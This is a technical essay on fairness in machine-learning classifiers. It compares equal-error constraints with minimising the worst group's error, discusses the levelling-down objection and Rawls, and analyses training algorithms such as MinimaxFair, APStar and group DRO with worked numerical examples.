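A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on that data may look fair there but not be fair for new people. Random forests account for three of the six cases in which the equalised odds gap grew. For equal selection rates, Narla found that choosing thresholds on separate data reversed two such failures, but did not report the same check for equalised odds.

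A smaller gap can also hide a large change in how a tool treats everyone. In consumer lending, a constraint on selection rates nearly equalised the rates for the richest and poorest borrowers. But the gradient boosting model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, although only 20% defaulted. Part of that increase arose because the software chose thresholds that maximised a different measure of accuracy from the original model's.

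Narla also noticed that identical runs gave different results until the software used a fixed random seed. The fairness measurements had varied because random draws decide the cases that fall between two thresholds.

### More than two classes

Many classifiers choose among more than two classes, such as income bands or grades. Equalised odds then requires that, for every true class j and predicted class i, the chance of predicting i for someone in class j is the same in every group. With four classes, sixteen rates have to match across groups.

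Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, work out what the most accurate classifier looks like under such constraints. It gives each class a score, adjusts the scores for fairness and picks the class with the highest result, choosing at random if there is a tie. The adjustment is simplest for equal selection rates, where the score for class i is

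ηᵢ(x) + the sum over groups a of λᵢₐ × (1 − pₐ(x)/ωₐ).

Here ηᵢ(x) is the probability that a person with features x belongs to class i, pₐ(x) is the probability that they belong to group a, and ωₐ is the group's share of the population. The number λᵢₐ, which can be positive or negative, sets how strongly the classifier corrects for that group. If λᵢₐ is positive, people who are more likely than average to belong to group a get a lower score for class i. For equalised odds, the adjustment also depends on how likely each true class is. With two classes, the rule reduces to a threshold.

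The classifier does not need a person's group as an input when it makes a decision, but it still relies on how well the person's other features predict their group. Post-processing requires a separate model to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each group, and the fairness guarantee weakens as these estimates get worse.

Zhang and colleagues derive a training method and a post-processing method from this result. The training method extends the game of Agarwal and colleagues. It avoids negative weights by adding the same constant to every class's weight, which leaves the best classifier unchanged. Zhang and colleagues prove that both methods approach the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the amount of data grows and the estimates improve.

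Zhang and colleagues tested the new methods on two income data sets, data from Brazilian school examinations, and photographs of celebrities. The new methods generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than existing ones, and the training method had the clearest advantage. Constraints usually reduced accuracy, though equalised odds sometimes increased it on one of the income data sets. Training with constraints and then post-processing usually did no better than the stronger of the two methods alone.

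## Why minimise the worst group's error instead of equalising errors?

Post-processing sometimes equalises error rates by randomly reversing some of the better-served group's predictions, which makes that group worse off without helping anyone in the other. Philosophers call this levelling down. Minimising the highest group error avoids it, because raising a better-served group's error does not by itself lower the highest error.

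### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, give the fullest version of the objection. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has a lower true positive rate for Black patients, so it misses a larger share of their future cancers. A hospital can help these patients by changing the system's least certain "low risk" predictions to "high risk". This causes more false alarms, but an unnecessary scan does much less harm than a missed cancer.

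At some point, further changes would cause too many false alarms. Suppose the system then detects 80% of future cancers in Black patients and 90% in white patients (both figures are invented). The hospital can still close the gap by changing some white patients' labels from "high risk" to "low risk". The system would then miss 200 instead of 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient would benefit.

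Fairness methods can make one group worse off without anyone having chosen this. An equality constraint fixes the gap between two groups' rates but not their level, so training leads to the level with the highest accuracy. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some, so the most accurate way to close a gap is often to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM AI Fairness 360. Researchers usually report only the remaining gap, which doesn't show whether one group gained or the other lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group.

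The toolkit results are weaker evidence than the cancer example, because the worse-off group did gain. Many people would accept a loss for one group if it made a gain for another possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that these tests cannot show whether the loss was necessary, and they propose minimum rate constraints, which avoid it where possible. Such a constraint sets a floor for each group, such as a true positive rate of at least 85%, so lowering a group's rate never helps to satisfy it. On census income data, a floor raised the share of women who received a positive decision until it matched the men's, without lowering the men's. But for a given gap between groups, this approach typically loses more accuracy than an equality constraint. Someone also has to choose the floor, and a very high one is easy to meet by flagging nearly everybody.

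Diana and colleagues object to equalising errors in tools that predict which children are at risk of harm. Most or all of the families such a tool assesses may be disadvantaged, so if equalising errors only raises one group's error, it cannot be defended as helping the poor at the expense of the rich.

### The egalitarian reply

A strict egalitarian would answer that inequality is bad in itself, even when it has no bad effects, so the hospital that misses more white patients' cancers has improved matters in at least one respect. The objection depends on the assumption that an outcome cannot be better in any respect if it is better for nobody, which philosophers still dispute.

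Most egalitarians are pluralists, who care about people's welfare as well as equality, so they can hold that levelling down improves a situation in one respect but makes it worse overall. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example of a lifeboat with three passengers that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Someone who valued only equality would let all three drown, while a pluralist could accept losing one passenger to save the other two.

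Equality can also matter because of its effects. Inequality can make the worst off servile and the better off arrogant, and it can divide a community. Levelling down does not always repair this damage. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but the closure reinforced the message of segregation.

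Mittelstadt and colleagues do accept levelling down in some cases. If a college cannot afford to fund women's sports as generously as it has funded men's, it may have to cut the men's budget. Levelling down can also be a tactic, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state's dispute over same-sex marriage was resolved. Similarly, a developer could deliberately worsen a model for a company's largest group of customers, so that the company could not profit from it until it worked for everyone.

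The sports exception depends on scarcity, which varies between uses of prediction. Detecting one patient's cancer does not normally prevent a hospital from detecting another's, and a court can release a harmless defendant without detaining somebody else. But when a shelter with 50 beds gives one to someone by mistake, another person cannot have it. The levelling-down objection is therefore stronger for diagnosis and detention than for allocating scarce places.

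### A two-line proof

The case for minimax fairness also has a mathematical part. Let h* be a model with the lowest worst-group error in some class of models, and let e be any model in the same class that gives every group the same error c. Then, for every group k,

εₖ(h*) ≤ maxⱼ εⱼ(h*)

maxⱼ εⱼ(h*) ≤ maxⱼ εⱼ(e) = c.

The first line holds because no group's error exceeds the highest group error. The second holds because h* has the lowest worst-group error in the class. So no group has a higher error under the minimax model than under the equal-error model.

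The proof holds for any data, number of groups or type of model, as long as both models come from the same class. It does not apply, for example, if only the equal-error model can use a person's group to make decisions. The proof is about each group's average error, so the minimax model can still misclassify individuals whom the equal-error model classifies correctly.

The proof does not cover equalised odds, which constrains two error rates at once. In this invented example, the base rate is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second.

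| Model | Overall error, first / second group | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | 25% / 16% | 10% / 10% | 40% / 40% |
| Minimax on overall error | 20% / 18% | 15% / 2.5% | 25% / 80% |

The minimax model has a worst-group error of 20%, compared with 25% under equalised odds. But the second group's overall error is higher, and the model misses twice as many of that group's positive cases. A designer could instead minimise the highest of the four false positive and false negative rates. That would guarantee only that none exceeds 40%, so a false positive rate could still rise well above 10%.

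If the only goal is to minimise the worst group's false positive rate, a tool can achieve it by flagging nobody. Every group's rate is then zero, but the tool is useless. Flagging everybody likewise brings every group's false negative rate to zero. Diana and colleagues therefore limit each group's false positive rate and minimise overall error within that limit.

### Three models and their costs

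Suppose group A makes up 80% of the population and group B 20%, and a designer has three models to choose from.

| Model | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average error | Mistakes per 1,000 people, A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 14% | 80 + 60 |
| 2 | 18% | 24% | 19.2% | 144 + 48 |
| 3 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 208 + 52 |

Ordinary training leads to model 1, minimising the worst group's error leads to model 2, and requiring equal error rates leads to model 3. Model 3 makes 64 more mistakes than model 2 in group A and 4 more in group B. Only someone who valued equality for its own sake, or for effects the table doesn't show, could prefer model 3 to model 2.

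The choice between models 1 and 2 is harder because neither model dominates the other, so the proof does not apply. Model 2 makes 12 fewer mistakes in group B but 64 more in group A, or more than five extra mistakes for each one avoided. Model 2 would still be the minimax choice even if its error in group A were 23.9%, which would mean about nine extra mistakes for each one avoided.

Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for the worse off, but not unlimited weight, so they could choose either model 1 or model 2. If a mistake in group B counts w times as much as one in group A, model 2 is better than model 1 when w is above 64/12, or about 5.3. No positive weight makes model 3 the best choice.

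Diana and colleagues propose a different compromise. The designer limits each group's error to somewhat above the minimax error, then minimises the average error within that limit. With a limit of 27%, the designer could choose between model 1 and model 2 at random for each person, with equal probability. The two groups' expected errors would be 14% and 27%, and the average would be 16.6%. A minimum rate constraint has the same form, but it sets a floor on each group's performance instead of a ceiling on its error.

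### Ties between minimax models

The minimax objective can also leave one group worse off without helping another. A fourth model with errors of 22% and 24% would tie with model 2, because both have a worst-group error of 24%, even though model 2 has a lower error for group A. The minimax Pareto fairness of Martinez and colleagues excludes the fourth model, because it discards any model if another has no higher error for any group and a lower error for at least one. It then chooses the remaining model with the lowest worst-group error. Martinez and colleagues assume that the training labels are trustworthy, which is doubtful for arrest records.

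Martinez and colleagues also show how to equalise errors when the law or a policy requires it. The designer starts from the minimax Pareto model and raises the error of the better-served groups until it matches that of the worst-served one. Randomly reversing about 9% of model 2's predictions for group A gives both groups an error of 24%, which is still lower than model 3's 26%. So even a designer who insists on equal errors has a reason to find the minimax model first.

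With two groups, the undominated model with the smallest gap is also the one with the lowest worst-group error, but with three groups these can be different models. For example, one model might have errors of 10%, 25% and 30%, and another 18%, 18% and 32%. Neither dominates the other. The second has the smaller gap between its highest and lowest errors, 14 points instead of 20, but the first has the lower worst-group error.

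Ties in worst-group error are also more common when there are more groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) extends the minimax idea beyond the worst-off group. Among the models with the lowest worst-group error, its criterion selects those with the lowest second-highest error, then those with the lowest third-highest error, and so on. The selected model can differ from the one chosen by breaking ties on overall error, as in this example of two models for three equally large groups.

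| Model | Group errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| X | 30%, 25%, 2% | 19% |
| Y | 30%, 20%, 14% | 21.3% |

Breaking the tie by overall error picks X. The lexicographic criterion picks Y, because its second-highest error is 20% instead of 25%.

A tiny error in estimating the first step of the extension can greatly change the later ones. Suppose one model has group errors of 50%, 50% and 0%, another has 51%, 0% and 50%, and the designer may mix them at random. The lowest possible worst-group error is 50%, and only the first model achieves it. But if the designer overestimates that figure by half a percentage point, an equal mix of the two models becomes acceptable, with errors of 50.5%, 25% and 25%. This halves the second group's error and raises the third group's from zero to 25%. Any estimate from a finite sample will be slightly wrong, so Diana and colleagues had to develop a more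 stable definition of approximate lexicographic fairness.

### Measuring each group against its own best

Some groups are harder to predict than others, whichever available model is used. If one group's error cannot fall below 30%, minimising the worst group's error may greatly reduce accuracy for other groups in order to lower that group's error from 32% to 31%. Two rival criteria compare each group's error with the lowest error that any model in the class achieves for that group.

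Minimax regret picks the model with the smallest worst-group regret, where regret is a group's error minus that lowest error. Marginal loss in PCA is the same kind of difference. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, use a ratio instead:

relative improvement = (baseline error − actual error) / (baseline error − lowest attainable error).

The baseline is a simple default, such as always predicting the most common class. A group's relative improvement is 0% if the model does no better than the baseline for that group, and 100% if the group's error is the lowest attainable. Under this criterion, the best model is the one whose lowest relative improvement across groups is highest.

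In the next example, the baseline errors are 50% for group A and 40% for group B, and the lowest attainable errors are 10% and 30%. Prediction can therefore lower group A's error by up to 40 percentage points and group B's by at most 10. The designer has three compromise models.

| Model | Error, A / B | Regret, A / B | Relative improvement, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 28% / 31% | 18 / 1 points | 55% / 90% |
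| Q | 16% / 36% | 6 / 6 points | 85% / 40% |
| R | 22% / 32% | 12 / 2 points | 70% / 80% |

P is best under the minimax objective, with a highest group error of 31%. Q is best under minimax regret, with a highest regret of 6 points. R is best under maximin relative improvement, with each group getting at least 70% of its possible improvement. Moving from R to P would lower group B's error by 1 point but raise group A's by 6.

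Han and colleagues show that the criteria also give different results on real data. They predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone, which is about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. They measured improvement over a baseline that predicts the average for everyone. Minimax regret achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions were therefore worse than the baseline. Maximin relative improvement achieved 57% for both groups. It cannot do worse than the baseline for any group if the baseline is one of the available models.

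The −74% sounds worse than it is, because the possible improvement for white workers was so small. If it is 1 unit for a white worker and 10 for a non-white worker, then switching from relative improvement to minimax regret means each white worker loses about 1.3 units and each non-white worker gains about 2.5. North Dakota was also an extreme case. Han and colleagues tried 400 combinations of state, grouping and single feature, and in 26% of them one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

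They justify the ratio with bargaining theory, which studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement. The groups are the parties, and the baseline is what they get if they fail to agree. With two groups, maximin relative improvement is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- No available model dominates the chosen one.
- Swapping the groups' labels changes nothing.
- Rescaling one group's losses, for example from dollars to cents, does not change the choice.
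- A larger class of models never harms a group if the baseline and the other group's lowest attainable error stay the same.

No rule meets all four conditions when there are more than two groups, so in that case Han and colleagues use a lexicographic version of their criterion and weaken the last condition. They do not claim that their criterion is always best, and they recommend first deciding which conditions matter for the task. Rescaling matters less when the loss is an error rate, which already has the same unit in every group. The ratio is also hard to estimate for a group with almost nothing to gain, because the denominator is close to zero.

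A more basic problem with both alternatives is that they take each group's lowest attainable error as given, even if it is high only because nobody collected useful data about that group. In the example, group B has no regret at an error of 30%, whereas the minimax objective counts the full 30%. A hospital that used minimax regret would have little reason to pay for better data on group B, because the data would lower the attainable error and so raise the group's regret until the model improved.

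### The comparison with Rawls

Researchers often describe minimax fairness as an application of John Rawls's political philosophy. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), for example, calls the model with the lowest worst-group error the "Rawls classifier". Rawls's difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". The principle accepts an inequality if removing it would not help the worst off, and the minimax objective ranks model 2 above model 3 for the same reason.

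Some descriptions of "Rawlsian" fairness lack even this resemblance. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes it as maximising the outcomes of the worst-performing group, but its formula minimises the variance of the groups' average utilities. If utility means accuracy, model 3 is best by that formula because its variance is zero, even though both groups are classified less accurately than under model 2.

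Rawls applied the principle to the basic structure of society, which an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) lists as the constitution, the judiciary, property, the economy and the family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, the principle governs the choice of an economic system and the distribution of income, wealth and positions of power. Legislators apply it when they design economic institutions and policies. Judges and administrators, the people most likely to use a risk tool, later apply the resulting laws to particular cases. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) likewise concludes that Rawls did not mean the principle to govern every algorithmic decision.

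The difference principle fits two of the main uses of prediction in this literature especially badly. Pretrial detention takes away liberty, and Rawls gave equal basic liberties priority over the difference principle. Medical care for people with serious disabilities also falls under other principles in his theory. A Rawlsian therefore could not support minimax fairness in either case just by citing the difference principle.

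The argument from uncertainty doesn't transfer easily either. In *A Theory of Justice*, people agree on principles in a fair initial situation, without knowing their position in society. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) presents this as an application of the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case when facing uncertainty. But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called that rule and his criterion of equity "two very different things". His main argument for the difference principle was reciprocity, meaning that the better off should not gain at the expense of the worse off. That argument fits the choice between models 1 and 2, since model 1 lowers group A's error by raising group B's. The economist John Harsanyi, a critic of Rawls, instead assumed that a person choosing has an equal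 chance of being anyone. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 people in the example would choose model 1, where the chance of a mistake is only 14%.

The lexicographic criterion is not clearly closer to Rawls's view. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) argues that Rawls did not intend a lexicographic rule, and that his least advantaged group includes more people than the very worst off. He defined that group by income and prospects, so it need not be the group for which a model makes the most mistakes.

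This difference can change which tool is better. Suppose group A receives 6 units of benefit from the rest of society and group B receives 1. One tool would add 4 units for A and 5 for B, and another would add 3 for A and 10 for B. The first tool is better for the worst-served group if we count only the benefits from the tool, because the minimum is 4 units instead of 3. But when we include benefits from the rest of society, A and B have 10 and 6 units with the first tool and 9 and 11 with the second, so the second is better for the worst-off group. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues more generally that applying the principle locally is not enough to secure fairness across society. To apply it as Rawls intended, a designer would need to know how each group fares outside the tool, which error rates do not measure.

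## How is a classifier with the lowest worst-group error trained?

The simplest way to minimise the worst group's error is to train a separate model for each group. Each group then has the lowest error possible with that class of model, so the highest group error is also as low as possible. But this requires knowing a person's group when making a decision about them, which can be illegal in areas such as credit and insurance. Diana and colleagues also point out that the groups must not overlap. A Black woman, for example, belongs both to the group of women and to the group of Black people, so either group's model could apply to her. There is also little data to train a separate model for a small group. Most methods therefore train on everyone's data together and give more weight to groups with high errors.

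### MinimaxFair as a game

Diana and colleagues' algorithm, MinimaxFair, sets up a game between a learner and a regulator, which are both parts of the program. Each group k starts with a weight λₖ equal to its share of the population. Every round has two steps:

1. The learner trains the model h with the lowest weighted error, which is the sum of λₖ × εₖ(h) over all groups.
2. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × εₖ(h)), where η is the step size.

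The weights of groups with high errors grow fastest, so those groups count for more in the next round. After T rounds, the output is a classifier that makes each decision with one of the learner's T models, chosen at random with equal probability. A group's error is therefore its average error over the T models.

Suppose the learner can choose among the three models from the previous section, whose errors for groups A and B are 10% and 30% (model 1), 18% and 24% (model 2), and 26% and 26% (model 3). Group A starts with a weight of 0.8 and group B with 0.2, and the step size is 1. The weighted errors below use weights rescaled to add up to 1.

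| Round | Group B's share of the weight | Weighted error, models 1 / 2 / 3 | Learner plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14.0% / 19.2% / 26% | Model 1 |
| 5 | 36% | 17.1% / 20.1% / 26% | Model 1 |
| 9 | 55% | 21.1% / 21.3% / 26% | Model 1 |
| 10 | 60% | 22.0% / 21.6% / 26% | Model 2 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 29.9% / 24.0% / 26% | Model 2 |

Switching from model 1 to model 2 lowers group B's error by 6 points and raises group A's by 8, so the learner switches once B's weight is more than 8/6 of A's. It plays model 1 for nine rounds and model 2 from round ten. After 100 rounds, the mixture's errors are 17.3% for group A and 24.5% for group B. Group B's error is half a point above model 2's 24% because of the first nine rounds, and this gap shrinks as the game continues. The learner never plays the equal-error model, because model 2 has a lower error for both groups and so a lower weighted error under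 any weights.

Here the best mixture is a single model, but sometimes it has to combine several. If there were only two models, one with an error of 10% for the first group and 30% for the second, and the other with the reverse, either one alone would leave a group at 30%. An equal mixture of the two has an error of 20% for both groups. In the game, the weights shift back and forth between the groups and the mixture's error approaches 20% for each, although the last model played still has an error of 30% for one group.

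### The number of rounds

Let OPT be the lowest worst-group error that any mixture can achieve. The best mixture has an error of at most OPT in every group, so its weighted error is also at most OPT. The learner always picks the lowest weighted error available, so it never exceeds OPT either. The regulator's rule ensures that the average weighted error is not far below the worst group's average error, and the largest possible shortfall is called the regret. Together these facts give

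worst group's error ≤ average weighted error + regret ≤ OPT + regret.

In the standard analysis, with K groups, losses between 0 and 1 and equal starting weights, the regret per round is at most

ln K/(ηT) + η/8.

This is smallest when η = √(8 ln K/T), where it equals √(ln K/(2T)). To get within ε of OPT, the algorithm therefore needs

T = ln K/(2ε²) rounds.

With four groups and ε = 0.05 (five percentage points), that is 278 rounds. Getting within one point takes 6,932 rounds, while doubling the number of groups to eight at ε = 0.05 takes only 416. However, MinimaxFair starts from population shares instead of equal weights, so the standard analysis replaces ln K with ln(1/p), where p is the smallest group's share. If that share is 5%, getting within five points takes 600 rounds instead of 278.

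In their proof, Diana and colleagues give the step size as 8 ln K/T, without the square root. This is probably a misprint, since elsewhere their step size shrinks as 1/√t. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) uses a step size proportional to 1/√T in a similar game, and *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* (Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro, 2024) also includes the square root.

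With the printed step size, the first term of the regret bound is always 1/8, so the guarantee never gets better than 12.5 percentage points. In the example with three models, group B's weight would never grow enough for the learner to switch from model 1, and the worst-group error would stay at 30% however many rounds the game lasted. With the square root, the worst-group error is 26.2% after 100 rounds and 24.2% after 10,000.

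### The exact-solver assumption

The bound also assumes that the learner finds the model with exactly the lowest weighted error in every round. This is realistic for linear regression with squared error, which is convex and easy to solve as long as no weight is negative. But no efficient algorithm is known for minimising 0/1 loss, the share of people a model misclassifies.

For classification, Diana and colleagues therefore train on log-loss, a smooth substitute that penalises confident mistakes heavily, and they call the result a "principled heuristic". With log-loss, the regulator can shift weight towards a group that doesn't have the highest error. Suppose a model is 99% confident in every prediction for group A and wrong 20% of the time, but is 60% confident in every prediction for group B and wrong 25% of the time. Group B has the higher error, but the average log-loss is 0.93 for group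 A and 0.61 for group B, so the regulator would shift weight towards A.

Martinez Gil and colleagues prove a bound that requires less of the solver, which only has to be approximately right. If each round's model has at most 1.1 times the lowest possible weighted error, and OPT is 20%, the bound on the mixture's worst-group error approaches 22%. They must assume that training on the substitute loss achieves such a factor, which is hard to check for a neural network.

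### A cap on group error

A second algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, finds the compromise from the previous section, which is the lowest average error with every group's error at or below a cap, γ. Each group's weight is now its population share plus a penalty that starts at zero. After each round, the regulator adds η × (εₖ(h) − γ) to the penalty but never lets it fall below zero.

With a cap of 27% and a step size of 1, the learner starts with model 1 again. Group B's error is three points over the cap, so its penalty rises by 0.03 per round. In round 30 the learner switches to model 2, whose error on group B is three points under the cap, and the penalty falls by 0.03. The learner then alternates between the two models, and the mixture approaches errors of 14% and 27%.

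Diana and colleagues prove that after

T = (1/ε² + 2K)²/(4ε²)

rounds, the average error is within ε of the best possible under the cap and no group exceeds the cap by more than ε. For four groups and ε = 0.05, this is about 16.6 million rounds, compared with 278 for MinimaxFair. Nobody could train that many models, so the result shows that the method converges but is no guide to when to stop. To cap false positive rates instead, the regulator adds the penalty only to people without the outcome.

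### The smallest group

These bounds describe errors on the training data. For new people, Diana and colleagues show that the gap between a group's training error and its true error is at most of the order of

√((d ln nₖ + ln(1/δ))/nₖ),

where nₖ is the number of people from group k in the data, d measures how flexible the class of models is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The guarantee for the worst group therefore depends on the smallest group, and more data on a large group does almost nothing to improve it.

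Even for a fixed model, an error of 24% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points when measured on 10,000 people and 4.3 points when measured on 100. With a group of 100, the regulator may be reacting mostly to noise. Switching to relative improvement as the criterion does not avoid the problem, since Han and colleagues find the same dependence on 1/√nₖ there.

### APStar

Martinez and colleagues adjust the weights differently. Their algorithm, APStar, keeps track of the lowest worst-group error so far. After each training run, it finds every group whose error is at or above that value and moves the weights part of the way towards an equal split among those groups. The steps get shorter until a model achieves a new lowest worst-group error. APStar returns the model with the lowest worst-group error it found, so no random mixture is needed.

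In the example with three models, a first step of one half moves the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6, so the learner picks model 2 after one update instead of nine. Martinez and colleagues also found that APStar was faster than an exponential rule like MinimaxFair's in simulations with three groups. But they have no proof that it always converges, and they acknowledge that updates of this kind could cycle in unusual cases.

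Returning one model can also be a disadvantage. In the example where one model has group errors of 10% and 30% and the other has 30% and 10%, APStar would stay at a worst-group error of 30%, because no choice of weights produces the mixture of the two. Martinez and colleagues avoid this in theory by assuming that the class of models includes every blend of two models' predicted probabilities, an assumption they consider reasonable for neural networks.

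Diana and colleagues object that APStar requires knowing the distributions behind the data. This objection seems to apply to only one of APStar's two versions, which estimates those distributions once and then uses a formula to calculate the best model for any set of weights. The other version retrains the model with each new set of weights.

### Sampling from the worst group

MinimaxFair needs a full training run for every change of weights, and so does the version of APStar that retrains the model. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, replace the run with a single small step:

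1. Measure each group's loss on a fixed comparison set.
2. Draw one new person from the group with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on that person.

If the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, the designer can average the parameters of the models from all T training steps into one ordinary model. The gap between its worst-group loss and the best possible shrinks at a rate of 1/√T. A second version of the algorithm reweights all the groups at each step, and its gap on the training data shrinks at a rate of 1/T. Cutting that gap to a tenth then takes about ten times as many steps instead of a hundred times as many.

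The guarantee holds for new people only if the algorithm can draw fresh data from whichever group currently has the highest error. If it can only resample people already in its data, the guarantee covers only training error. The comparison set must also include enough people from every group, so the size of the smallest group again limits the guarantee.

Abernethy and colleagues accept the criticism that the minimax objective can concentrate on one group that is hard to predict. As a remedy, they suggest mixing each group's data with data from the whole population. If the population's share of the mix is p, the algorithm minimises

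(1 − p) × worst-group error + p × average error.

In the example with three models, this selects model 2 if p is below about 0.54 and model 1 if p is above it. A cap on group error gives the designer finer control, because it can also select any mixture of the two models.

### Group DRO and networks that fit perfectly

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies the minimax objective to large neural networks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to try to stop networks from relying on misleading shortcuts. They placed pictures of waterbirds mostly on water backgrounds and landbirds mostly on land, so a network could do well just by recognising the background. They treated each combination of bird and background as a group, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Minimising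 the worst group's loss also protects against changes in how common the groups are, because a network's average loss on any mix of groups cannot exceed its loss on the worst one.

The method often fails if the network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly. The training error is then zero in every group, so the weighted error is zero whatever the weights and gives no basis for changing them. Ordinary training also reaches zero training error in every group. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods on classifying the birds, identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another. They tested networks trained to a near-perfect fit and networks whose training stopped early.

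| Worst-group error on new data | Ordinary, near-perfect fit | Group DRO, near-perfect fit | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 40% | 23% | 93% | 14% |
| Hair colour | 59% | 59% | 75% | 12% |
| Sentence pairs | 34% | 34% | 34% | 22% |

When the networks fit the training data almost perfectly, group DRO made almost no difference to worst-group error for hair colour or sentence pairs. It did lower the error for the birds, although Sagawa and colleagues write that they found no improvement. Stopping training early greatly lowered group DRO's worst-group error on all three tasks. It raised the worst-group error of ordinary training on the birds and hair colour, because a network that cannot fit every example fits the small groups worst. A strong penalty on large parameters had similar effects on the two image tasks.

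Even with that penalty, training and test accuracy differed by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group of birds and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest giving small groups priority by adding C/√nₖ to each group's training loss, where nₖ is the group's size and C is a constant the designer tunes. A small group's few training examples may also represent it poorly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) finds that group DRO remains vulnerable when the members of a small group differ between the training data and later use, and extends the method to allow for this.

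### Held-out data for the regulator

Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro, who had developed APStar, proposed a fix in 2024 that does not depend on early stopping or a strong penalty. Their regulator measures group errors on held-out data, as APStar already did. A network that has memorised its training data still makes mistakes on this data, so these errors show which group needs more weight. The regulator can also use the actual share of mistakes instead of a smooth substitute, because only the learner needs a smooth loss.

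Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, continued training on log-loss pushes the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The group weights gradually stop affecting the boundary, so choosing better weights does not help. Martinez Gil and colleagues change the loss so that, in the linear case they analyse, the required distance between the boundary and a group's examples (the margin) is proportional to the group's weight.

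On the bird images, the worst-group error was 33.2% with group DRO, 16.5% with the held-out data and 10.1% with both the held-out data and the new loss. The improvement was much smaller on census income data, where the corresponding errors were 24.6%, 23.6% and 22.8%.

Holding out examples leaves fewer for training, which is a real drawback when a group has only 56. Reusing the held-out examples also weakens the guarantee for the mixture, since each round's weights depend on the same few people. Martinez Gil and colleagues deploy only the final model, which has a better generalisation bound and performed about as well as the mixture in their experiments.

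### Newer saddle-point solvers

The goal in all these games is a saddle point, a model and a set of weights such that neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. If both players take small gradient steps, they may circle the saddle point without reaching it, so many guarantees apply only to an average or mixture of the models produced during training.

Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, prove a guarantee for the last model instead. Their method builds on the extragradient algorithm, in which both players take a trial step, then return to where they started and take the actual step using the gradients from the trial point. Their method sets the step size from how quickly the gradients change, so the designer does not have to work it out in advance. The proof requires a convex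 loss, which rules out most neural networks. *DAMA* (2025) is a solver for non-convex problems whose data are spread over a network of computers. One of its tests trains a neural network to recognise ten types of clothing, treating each type as a group.

Shen and Kılınç-Karzan tested minimax fairness on two synthetic data sets, with 10 and 20 groups of 200 people each. The version of their method whose proof covers this loss reached high precision in less than five seconds on both. Most of the rival methods failed with numerical overflow, and the one that did not was much slower. The paper gives the labels as 0 and 1 and the loss as exp(−y × score), which always equals 1 when y is 0, so as printed, people with that label have no influence on training. The formula would work with labels of −1 and 1, so this may be another misprint. In any case, the experiment measured only how fast the solvers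 converge, not how the classifiers perform on new people.

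## Does training for the worst-off group help in practice?

Minimax training takes more computation than ordinary training and usually raises the average error, so it is worth using only if it clearly lowers the worst group's error. In the earliest experiments it sometimes did, by a wide margin, but later work found that ordinary training often gets the worst group's error just as low.

### The experiments of Diana and colleagues

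Diana and colleagues tested their algorithms on six data sets. The ones most relevant to fairness are small; they include 4,904 defendants from COMPAS and 1,594 U.S. communities. For these, they report errors on the training data, so the figures do not measure how the models would perform on new data.

On COMPAS, MinimaxFair was tested against the game-based method of Agarwal and colleagues, which was used to equalise overall error. The groups were races and sexes, so each defendant belonged to two groups. The minimax model's group errors ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%. The equal-error model had an error of 38% to 39% in every group, so every group, including the worst-off, had a lower error under the minimax model.

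Neither method had an exact solver for classification, and the equal-error method's negative weights rule out logistic regression. Diana and colleagues therefore gave both methods the same heuristic learner, a paired regression classifier. It uses one linear regression to predict the penalty for flagging a person and another to predict the penalty for not flagging them, then picks the option with the lower prediction. Using the same learner makes the comparison more even, but neither model is necessarily the best for its criterion.

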